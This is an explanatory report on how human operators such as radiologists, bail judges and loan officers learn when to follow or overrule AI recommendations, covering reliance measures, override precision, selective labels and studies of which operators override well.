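# Strategic AI literacy: how human operators learn from disagreeing with AI, and how organisations build the skill

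## What operators do and what strategic AI literacy means

Strategic AI literacy is the skill of judging when to follow, question or overrule a particular AI system, and of improving that judgement by finding out how earlier disagreements with it turned out. Operators need this skill. An operator is anyone who uses or oversees an AI system and can accept or reject its proposals, such as a radiologist who reads scans with detection software or a pilot watching an autopilot. Researchers studied such people in process plants and cockpits long before current AI. More recent experiments give doctors or volunteers a model's advice and record what they do with it.

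### A disagreement over a mammogram

A radiologist in the German breast screening programme looks at four X-ray images of a woman's breasts and judges them normal. Her software has scored the same images as highly suspicious but does not show her the score while she reads. Once she enters her verdict, an alert marks the suspicious region and prompts her to look again. If she accepts the alert, the case goes to a conference of at least three radiologists. If she rejects it, her verdict stands and the case goes no further unless the second radiologist, who reads every scan independently, has found something.

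*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on this system's use at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. At least one radiologist used the software on the scans of 260,739 women, and the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected it 1,156 times, and the study could not determine whether they were right, because it takes two to three years of follow-up to see which of the women develop cancer. Radiologists also disagreed with the software about some of the least suspicious scans, which it tags as normal. Of the scans with that tag, 8,032 still went to a conference, and 20 of those women had cancer.

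Many operators have more than two choices. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 British consultant cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted their diagnosis of coronary artery disease. The cardiologists tended to keep their own view and look for corroboration from another test, a second opinion or a fresh look at the patient's data. These checks take time, and a screening radiologist with hundreds of images to read each week can hardly do them whenever a doubt arises.

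### The basic terms

An override is an operator's decision to act against the AI's recommendation. The 1,156 rejected alerts were overrides. Heart specialists interviewed for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* also overrode the AI when they found coronary disease on scans it had reported as normal or low risk and sent the patients on for treatment. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), requires that people overseeing a system be able to "disregard, override, or reverse" its output. The joint decision is the final decision the operator makes after seeing the AI's advice. The radiologist's final verdict is the joint decision whether she changes her original verdict after the alert or rejects the alert and keeps it.

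Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when a radiologist clears a scan that contains a tumour because the software tagged it normal. Under-reliance is rejecting right advice, as when she dismisses an alert that marks a real tumour. When operator and AI start out on different sides of a yes-or-no question, there are four possible endings:

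| Operator's first judgement | AI's advice | Joint decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance (a correct override) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

Researchers disagree on how to treat cases where the operator and the AI agreed from the start. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten scored every case, so an operator who independently made the same mistake as the AI counted as over-relying, even though the advice had changed nothing. Another ten concentrated on disagreements, which comes closer to measuring the skill at issue, because people who merely happen to reach the same answers as the AI are not mistaken for people who can tell good advice from bad. Twenty of the 22 experiments used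 novices, which limits how far the results apply to hospital or airline staff.

Judging whether an operator was "right" or "wrong" also takes care when some errors do more harm than others. In the German study, 204 of the 1,077 accepted alerts, about 19%, ended in a cancer diagnosis. It would be odd to call the other 873 acceptances over-reliance. Missing a tumour does much more harm than taking an unneeded second look, so a radiologist can be right to act on an alert that is probably false.

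Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes it as deferring to a system even when contrary evidence is available. Automation bias is a habit, whereas over-reliance happens on a given case, and even an operator without the habit will sometimes follow bad advice. Eisemann and colleagues think that showing the alert only after the radiologist's own reading limits the bias, and that the "normal" tag may exploit it because radiologists see it before they read the scan. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans with that tag and 30 seconds on scans with no label. Some of that gap may be because the tagged scans were easier to read.

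Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Most organisations hope for this when they keep a person in the process, but it often doesn't happen. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, an AI system working alone was right on 94.1% of cases, while radiologists free to use its output as they saw fit were right on 93.4%. Yet the AI missed 37 fractures that the radiologists found, and found 57 that they missed. The two differed on 144 of 1,143 cases, and the radiologists would have beaten the AI if they had been right on somewhat more of those 144.

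Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, found a wider gap. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 images of eardrums, then did so again three months later with an AI's answer on the screen. The AI alone was right on 95% of the main diagnoses. Average accuracy in the three groups of clinicians ranged from 54% to 79% without the AI and from 87% to 94% with it, so the advice helped a great deal but did not produce complementarity. A clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. Final diagnoses were correct in 95.9% of the cases where the clinician then adopted the AI's answer and in 31.7% of those where the clinician did not. The test somewhat overstated the AI's accuracy, because the same two specialists labelled the training and test images and excluded every image on which they disagreed.

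Other studies found the opposite. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which concerned children with brittle bones, reports 86 occasions on which most of the radiologists contradicted the AI. The radiologists were right on 76 of them. Following the AI when in doubt would have served the ear clinicians well but these radiologists badly. The operator's seniority also matters. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a Singapore study, the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents.

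### Where the problem was first described

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Both jobs are harder than they look. People cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average, though they have had little practice.

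Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the machine decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument is weaker when the operator has facts about the case that the machine lacks, or knows where the machine tends to go wrong, because the operator can use that knowledge to check its decisions.

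Bainbridge held that operators develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, and that people taught it as classroom theory, without practical exercises, will not understand or remember much of it. The first supervisors of automated plants relied on their experience of running those plants by hand, which their successors would not have. Bainbridge therefore called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

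*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews what makes people rely on machines too much or too little. One of their examples of misuse, meaning reliance that the machine did not merit, is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. For disuse, Lee and See cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, so an operator may trust a system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

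They also defined correct trust in a machine more exactly, in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. Resolution is how much that trust changes when the system's capability changes. If a system is right 99% of the time on one kind of case and 60% on another, an operator who trusts it about equally on both has poor resolution, even though her trust may be correct on average. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular function of the system and to the current situation, rather than to the machine as a whole.

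General wariness can't replace any of this. Lee and See report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. They suggest this may be because trusting people adjust their trust more readily to what the machine is doing.

### Three kinds of knowledge

"AI training" covers three kinds of knowledge, which differ in how specific they are. The first is how AI works in general, such as the fact that a model learns from examples and can fail on cases unlike them. The second is how to operate a tool. The German radiologists, for example, were taught the software's functions and the meaning of its tags and alerts before they began. The third is when to trust a particular system on a particular case.

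A radiologist could master the first two and still not know what to do when the alert opens. To decide well, she needs to know the system's failure patterns, meaning describable kinds of case on which it errs unusually often. An overall score doesn't show these patterns. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) asks what 85% accuracy on a standard test of language models is supposed to mean to an everyday user. Even an expert couldn't tell from that figure which 15% to worry about.

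She also needs to know what private information she holds, meaning relevant facts that the AI was not given. The cardiologists whom Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed said disagreements arose mainly because the AI could not take account of the patient's history and other illnesses. Trial data in the same paper partly fit this explanation. An AI reading heart ultrasound scans agreed with cardiologists less often when the patient had diabetes, high blood pressure or known coronary disease, though this does not show that the cardiologists were right.

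### What the term means

In this report, "strategic AI literacy" means an operator's skill in judging when to follow, question or overrule a given AI system, and in learning from the results. "AI literacy" alone means general knowledge of what AI systems are, what they can do and what they get wrong. Strategic AI literacy has no settled definition, and AI literacy has no universally accepted one either, according to *Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Sustainable Development* (2026). York University's *AI Literacy in Postsecondary Education* (2025) uses "institutional/strategic" for frameworks aimed at deans and planners, and *AI literacy as a strategic leadership capability* (2026) is about university leaders. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) is closer to the operator's problem, since it contrasts students' "strategic" reliance on chatbots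 with "dependent" reliance.

Discussions of AI literacy in that general sense usually start with *What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020), which draws on 150 documents to identify what people without technical training should know. Long and Magerko define AI literacy as competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool at home and at work. They do not include programming among these competencies. Their framework covers what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it.

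One of Long and Magerko's competencies is close to strategic AI literacy. It is the ability to identify which types of problem AI handles well or badly, and to use this to decide when to use AI and when to rely on human skill. This competency concerns kinds of problem and AI in general, and a choice that someone can make before opening any program, whereas the operator already has one system's answer to one case on the screen, and it conflicts with her own. General lists of strengths also go out of date. In 2020 Long and Magerko wrote that people remained better at most tasks needing creativity or the transfer of knowledge. Few would now say this without qualification, and Long and Magerko themselves expected their framework to change.

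Their definition does leave room for the narrower skill, since an operator who overrules a system for good reasons is evaluating it critically. Passlack, Hammerschmidt and Posegga (2025), in *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, suggest how the general definition and the narrower skill are related. They treat AI literacy as a toolbox, with each use of AI calling for a different combination of tools. They also separate knowledge, which a person can hold passively, from skills, which grow through practice on specific tasks. They ask for a "role-ability fit", a match between the responsibilities an organisation gives people and their capacity to carry them out. A hospital would lack this fit if it held a radiologist responsible for every alert she rejected but trained her only to operate the software.

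Whether an organisation can close that gap depends on whether people can learn the skill, from a course, practice cases or a record of their own overrides, and whether joint decisions then improve. Trials of trained physicians have begun to test this. Learning the skill does not guarantee better decisions. An operator may learn exactly where a system fails and still decide no better, because such cases are too rare to matter or because she spends three seconds on each image, as the clinicians in Yi and colleagues' study typically did when they had a full minute available.

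## Measuring who is right when operator and AI disagree

To find out whether an operator's overrides help, an organisation needs four facts about each case: the operator's judgement before seeing the AI's advice, the advice itself, the operator's final decision, and what turned out to be true. The advice and the final decision are easy to log, but the first judgement is easily lost because many systems show the advice and the case together. The truth can take years to emerge, and in some cases it never does.

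Unless operators record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether the advice changed their minds or merely matched what they already thought. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore had people decide alone, then see the advice, then decide again. They scored only the cases where the first judgement and the advice differed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which had people decide both before and after seeing the advice.

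The procedure has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people may stick to their first answer, and that in many workplaces people don't make a first decision without the AI. Deciding twice also takes time. An organisation that can't ask for two judgements on every case can ask for them on a random sample.

### A worked example

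Suppose a loan officer and an AI each judge whether 1,000 applicants will repay. Assume for now that the lender learns the truth about all of them, including those it turns down.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Officer wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Working alone, the AI is right on 90% of applicants and the officer on 80%. The question has only two possible answers, so they disagree on exactly the 220 cases where one is right and the other is wrong.

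The officer now sees the AI's advice and decides again, keeping her view whenever the AI agrees with her. Of the 60 cases where only she was right, she overrides the AI in 30 and follows it in the other 30. Of the 160 where only the AI was right, she overrides it in 40 and follows it in 120. She is now right on 740 + 30 + 120 = 890 applicants, so joint accuracy is 89.0%. The advice raised her accuracy by nine points, but the lender would have done slightly better using the AI alone.

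Suppose training then changes which advice she rejects. She overrides the AI in 40 of the 60 cases where only she was right, and in 20 of the 160 where only the AI was right. She is now right on 740 + 40 + 140 = 920 applicants, a joint accuracy of 92.0%, which is better than either of them alone.

Even if she settled every disagreement correctly, she could not get past 96.0%. On the remaining 40 cases she and the AI make the same mistake, so no disagreement arises to prompt a second look. (Where there are more than two possible answers, as in most medical diagnosis, two wrong answers can differ, and some of these cases would come to light.)

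Overriding the AI well can therefore add at most six points to its 90%. An organisation should work out this margin before it pays for training, because it can be tiny. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the margin for an earlier experiment in which volunteers tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the volunteers that even ideal decisions about when to follow it would hardly have improved on the AI alone.

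### Three measures of skill

Override precision is the share of overrides that are right. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures instead group disagreements by who was right at first. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the operator adopts the AI's answer, out of those where only the AI was right at first. Relative self-reliance is the share in which she keeps her own answer, out of those where only she was right at first.

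| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | 890/1,000 = 89.0% | 920/1,000 = 92.0% |
| Override precision | 30/70 = 43% | 40/60 = 67% |
| Relative AI reliance | 120/160 = 75% | 140/160 = 87.5% |
| Relative self-reliance | 30/60 = 50% | 40/60 = 67% |

Override precision and relative self-reliance both happen to be 40/60 after training. The 60 is the number of times the officer overrode the AI in the first measure, and the number of times she should have overridden it in the second.

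An organisation needs both reliance measures, because an operator can get a perfect score on either one without using judgement. An officer who always follows the AI scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who judged hotel reviews with plain AI advice scored 29.6% on relative AI reliance and 71.9% on relative self-reliance. They mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was right. A workplace shouldn't expect the same rates, because the researchers chose the reviews so that the AI would be wrong on half of them.

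A single combined score can hide what changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised an overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

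Unlike the two reliance measures, override precision doesn't depend on a first judgement. Schoeffer and colleagues show how to calculate the number of right and wrong overrides on yes/no questions from three totals. If the AI was right on 900 of 1,000 cases, the officer overrode it 70 times, and her final decisions were right on 890, then 30 of the overrides were right and 40 were wrong. It also follows that she accepted wrong advice 70 times. The totals don't show that in 30 of those cases she had the right answer and gave it up, while in the other 40 she never had it. Better judgement about when to override would help only with the 30.

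These measures all assume a yes/no answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the gap between that figure and their first estimate. If the officer values a house at £200,000, the AI estimates £240,000 and she settles on £210,000, the weight of advice is 0.25. Reliance is harder to measure with chatbots, because someone may accept a chatbot's argument but reject its recommendation, and it is unclear whether that counts. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests comparing a user's draft with the final text, and checking later whether the user achieved what they wanted.

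### When an override pays

Every right override adds one correct decision to the AI's total, and every wrong one subtracts one. Before training, the result is 900 + 30 − 40 = 890 correct decisions, and after training it is 900 + 40 − 20 = 920. Overriding therefore improves on the AI alone only if more than half of the overrides are right.

The same rule holds for a single case. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the officer should override the AI when she is more likely to be right than it is, which on a yes/no question means a chance above 50%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule for questions with any number of possible answers. If she has information the model lacks, she can be more likely to be right than even the best possible model.

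Some kinds of override can lower accuracy even when more than half of all overrides are right. Suppose 30 of the trained officer's 60 overrides concern self-employed applicants, and 27 of those are right. The other 30 concern salaried applicants, and only 13 are right. If she stopped overriding the AI on salaried applicants, joint accuracy would rise from 92.0% to 92.4%.

The two kinds of mistake seldom cost the same. Let p be the officer's chance of being right in a yes/no disagreement, W the cost of a wrong override and F the cost of wrongly following the AI. If she overrides, the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If she follows, it is p × F. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

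p > W / (W + F).

With equal costs, this comes to one half. Suppose a default costs the lender five times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. If the AI recommends approval and the officer wants to reject, W is 1 and F is 5, so she should override if the applicant has more than a one-in-six chance (about 17%) of defaulting. If the AI recommends rejection and she wants to approve, W is 5 and F is 1, so she should override only if the applicant is more than 83% likely to repay.

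With costs like these, a change that improves accuracy can lose money. If all 60 of the trained officer's overrides had been approvals, the 40 right ones would have gained the lender 40 units and the 20 wrong ones would have cost it 100. If all 70 of her overrides before training had been rejections, the 30 right ones would have saved 150 units and the 40 wrong ones would have cost 40. The lender would have gained even though her overrides lowered accuracy. Where costs differ this much, an organisation should calculate override precision separately for each direction of override.

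### Why override rates and trust ratings mislead

A manager cannot tell from a low override rate whether the operators are careless or the AI is good. In the worked example, training cuts overrides only from 7% of cases to 6%, while joint accuracy rises by three points. With 70 overrides, joint accuracy could have been as low as 83%, if all of them were wrong, or as high as 95%, if they had included all 60 cases where only the officer was right.

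Schoeffer and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. By their formula, if an AI is right 90% of the time and people override 7% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere between 83% and 97%. The upper limit is higher than in the worked example because the formula lets people catch any of the AI's errors, including those they would have made themselves. The override rate is informative only when it is extreme. Someone who overrides such an AI more than 20% of the time will do worse than the AI alone, because fewer than half of those overrides can correct a mistake.

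Agreement rates have the same weakness, and they also count cases where the advice made no difference. Before training, the officer's final decisions match the AI's on 93% of applicants, but the two had agreed on 78% from the start.

An operator can also override the AI the right number of times but in the wrong cases. After training, the officer overrides the AI 60 times, exactly as often as she should, and still gets 40 disagreements wrong. Guo and colleagues measure two losses separately, one from following an AI too often or too rarely and the other from following it in the wrong cases. Before training, the officer is seven points below the 96% ceiling, one because she makes ten overrides too many and six because she picks the wrong cases. No real officer could reach the ceiling, so training could never recover all six. Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which volunteers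 answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The researchers who ran the experiment had suspected over-reliance. The volunteers did follow the AI too often, but they lost little from this compared with following it on the wrong questions.

Asking operators how much they trust the system is easier than any of this, but trust ratings are a poor guide even to how often people follow advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Trust ratings are an even poorer guide to whether people follow the right advice. Schemmer and colleagues showed some participants only the AI's advice, and showed others the advice with the words that had influenced it highlighted. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9%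 with it, but average trust was almost identical (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), so a trust survey would have missed the difference. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

### When the outcome never arrives

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. A court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have returned for trial, and an employer never sees the work of an applicant it didn't hire. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get an observed outcome, or "label". D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

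Selective labels can badly distort an override log. Suppose that in the officer's 70 overrides before training, she approved 35 applicants the AI advised rejecting and rejected 35 it advised approving. The lender sees that 20 of the 35 approved applicants repaid, and calculates an override precision of 57%. But only 10 of the 35 rejected applicants would have defaulted, which the lender can't see, so the true figure is 30/70, or 43%. From its records alone, the lender could conclude only that the figure is between 29% and 79%. It can't complete the four-way table either, because it doesn't know whether the applicants rejected by both officer and AI would have repaid.

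Evaluators can use approved applicants to estimate how rejected applicants with similar records would have behaved, but this fails if the officer acted on private information, such as something an applicant mentioned in an interview. The rejected applicants then differ from the approved ones in the respect that made her reject them. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information produces misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) has to assume, to get exact answers from court records, that judges use no unrecorded information that bears on the outcome and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The second assumption can also fail because some offenders are ineligible for bail, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence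 of expert consistency* (2018) points out.

The most reliable remedy is a random audit, in which the lender approves some of the officer's rejected loans, chosen by lottery. If it approves 7 of the 35 rejected loans and 2 of the borrowers default, it can estimate that the officer was right about 10 of the 35, which brings override precision back to 43%. Seven cases are far too few to rely on, but the estimate is unbiased. The selection has to be random because an officer who chose the cases herself would pick the ones she was least sure about.

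A lender can budget for a few bad loans, but a court can hardly release defendants at random when a judge considers them dangerous. Audits are easier to justify in breast screening, where a hospital could offer an extra test to a random sample of the women whose alerts a radiologist had rejected, instead of waiting years to learn whether the radiologist was right.

Expert panels are an alternative where an audit would be too dangerous or expensive. Several experts judge the case without knowing what the operator or the AI concluded. This works best when the file contains most of the evidence, as with an X-ray. A panel reviewing a bail decision would have to guess what the defendant will do, just as the judge did. Panels can also share the operators' prejudices. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* lists labels that depend on individual discretion among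 those at high risk of bias. Organisers may also drop the cases on which the experts disagree, as Yi and colleagues did with their eardrum images. That removes some of the hardest cases, where an operator's judgement may matter most.

The third remedy compares decision-makers who receive similar cases. Suppose the lender assigns applications by rota, and a strict officer and a lenient one each receive 1,000 that the AI recommends approving. The strict officer rejects 300, and 28 of the 700 she approves default. The lenient officer rejects 100, and 63 of his 900 default. If he approves everyone she would have approved, the 200 extra people he lends to account for the 35 extra defaults, a rate of 17.5%. The lender can't observe whether the people she rejected would have defaulted, but his results suggest that about 17.5% of her extra overrides were right. If a default costs five times as much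 as a lost customer, that is just above the one in six needed for those overrides to break even.

Researchers have used the same idea to study bail judges. Chen, Li and Mao (2023) explain in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that the decision-makers must differ in strictness and cases must be assigned to them at random. To draw exact conclusions about all applicants, not only those on whom the officers differ, they must also assume that the gap between strict and lenient officers is unrelated to the applicants' hidden risk. They consider this assumption too strong, understandably, since a strict officer is trying to spot hidden risk.

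Without that assumption, the method gives a range. The lenient officer's records contain 63 defaults and 100 unknown outcomes, so between 6.3% and 16.3% of the applicants the AI wanted to approve would have defaulted. The strict officer's records alone would give a range of 2.8% to 32.8%. Because the rota gave both officers similar applicants, the lender can apply the narrower range to the strict officer's applicants too.

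## Choosing who may override the AI

Once an organisation can tell good overrides from bad ones, it can check whether the same people keep making the good ones. If they do, it might let only those people overrule the AI. The most detailed evidence comes from the bail courts of a large American city, where 62 judges used the same algorithm from 2016 to 2020. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 10% of these judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 90% did worse, and most of them chose no better than chance.

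### How the judges compared with the algorithm

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free until trial. By law, judges in this city could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age and past convictions, and recommended detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Of those defendants, 54% went free anyway. Of the defendants it recommended for release, 12% stayed in jail.

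The misconduct rate among defendants a judge releases depends partly on how strict she is, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of her defendants, they estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm would get the same result, however strict she is, so a different result means that she released different people.

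Suppose a judge and the algorithm would each release 800 of 1,000 defendants. Both would release the same 700, and each would also release 100 people whom the other would detain. If 20 of the judge's 100 commit misconduct and 12 of the algorithm's 100 would have, her choices have produced eight extra cases among 800 releases, raising the misconduct rate by one percentage point.

The selective-labels problem arises here too, because the judge detained the 100 defendants the algorithm would have released, so there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this by comparing strict and lenient judges, whom the court's rota assigned to cases more or less at random. For defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the trend to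 a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at different risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each level of strictness.

In the 2023 working paper, which has the fuller figures, judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of judges would have had less misconduct if they had released defendants at random. The judges kept about one defendant in six in jail, yet 15.9% of those they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the court had released everyone.

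These shares are estimates, and the 69% is rough, with a margin of error from about 40% to nearly all the judges. The 90% is firmer. It hardly changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so it is unlikely that the judges were accepting missed court dates to prevent serious crime. Against a more sophisticated algorithm, the share of judges who did worse rose to 95%. But the researchers scored each judge's decisions as a whole, so even a judge in the 90% may have made many good overrides.

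### What the better judges did differently

The differences between judges persisted over time, so they were not just luck. Angelova and colleagues divided each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how much worse than the algorithm the judge would do in the later one. For every percentage point worse they predicted, judges did 0.69 points worse.

They still couldn't rank individual judges reliably, since the average judge had only about 610 cases, so they compared two groups instead. The "high-skill" group contained every judge with more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm, so it probably included some who didn't beat it.

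The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar risk scores and records. They weren't distinguished by years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree or a past career as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but this could be chance, since eight characteristics were tested.

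The high-skill and low-skill judges differed in how well they used private information, meaning anything about the defendant that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers built a model that copied each judge's habits by predicting their decisions only from facts the algorithm also had. The copies of the high-skill and low-skill judges performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The real high-skill judges did better than their copies, while the real low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

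Both groups saw the same kind of report, which included details that the algorithm ignored. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

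High-skill judges were also more likely to attach conditions to release, such as drug and alcohol treatment or supervision. Some of their advantage may therefore come from these conditions rather than from better choices about whom to release.

The low-skill judges also reacted more to dramatic events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide, rape or other serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. High-skill judges' release rate didn't measurably change. Such a case gave judges almost no information about later defendants, and usually a different judge had granted the release.

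### When operators know something the AI doesn't

The bail study suggests that good overrides come from relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose buyers had such facts about some products but not others. The retailer used an algorithm to flag poorly selling products for removal from its stores, and the buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. For a year, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. It could then compare sales of the same products with and without the override.

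The overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overall figure was negative because most of the products were older. A new part has no sales history for an algorithm to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through the dealer, so manufacturers see early demand that the retailer doesn't, and the buyers talked to those manufacturers regularly. Once a part had been on sale for years, the algorithm could learn more from the sales data than a buyer could from those conversations.

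Other research on forecasting fits this pattern. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of work at another large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when they overrode the model because past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but made them worse when they gave in to pressure from others in the business. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments helped for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially large ones. This may be because people are tempted to raise a forecast when they hope for good sales, but seldom lower one without a definite reason.

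Operators can also know more than the AI when its input data is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-maltreatment hotline where a technical fault made the software display some incorrect risk scores. Call workers, who could check the score against the caller's account, were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The result doesn't show that they could improve on a correctly calculated score, which is much harder than noticing an incorrect one.

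In hiring, meeting applicants face to face often didn't help, though it seems as if it should provide private information too. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied companies that used a test to grade job applicants, with green as the best grade and yellow below it. As Carrier Management (2015) describes the findings, recruiters sometimes hired a yellow applicant over a green one, whom the company later hired for another opening. Those green applicants stayed in the job about 8% longer than the yellow ones chosen ahead of them. Managers who overrode the test more often also had hires who left sooner. A recruiter might answer that she wanted productive staff, not only staff who would stay.

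An operator who has useful information that the AI lacks may still combine it poorly with the AI's advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied what professional radiologists could see. Patient information that the AI lacked improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave these predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, though the two overlap. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate findings would be. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these errors, it is usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI advice.

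### Spotting good operators in advance

Experience, the obvious criterion for selection, predicts little among people who are already qualified. It made no difference among the bail judges. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI help.

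*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result among 223 dermatologists who judged whether skin lesions were malignant. The AI was right on 19 of 24 images. More experienced dermatologists followed it less, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their caution gained them little. With the AI's advice, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points among those with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 points among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

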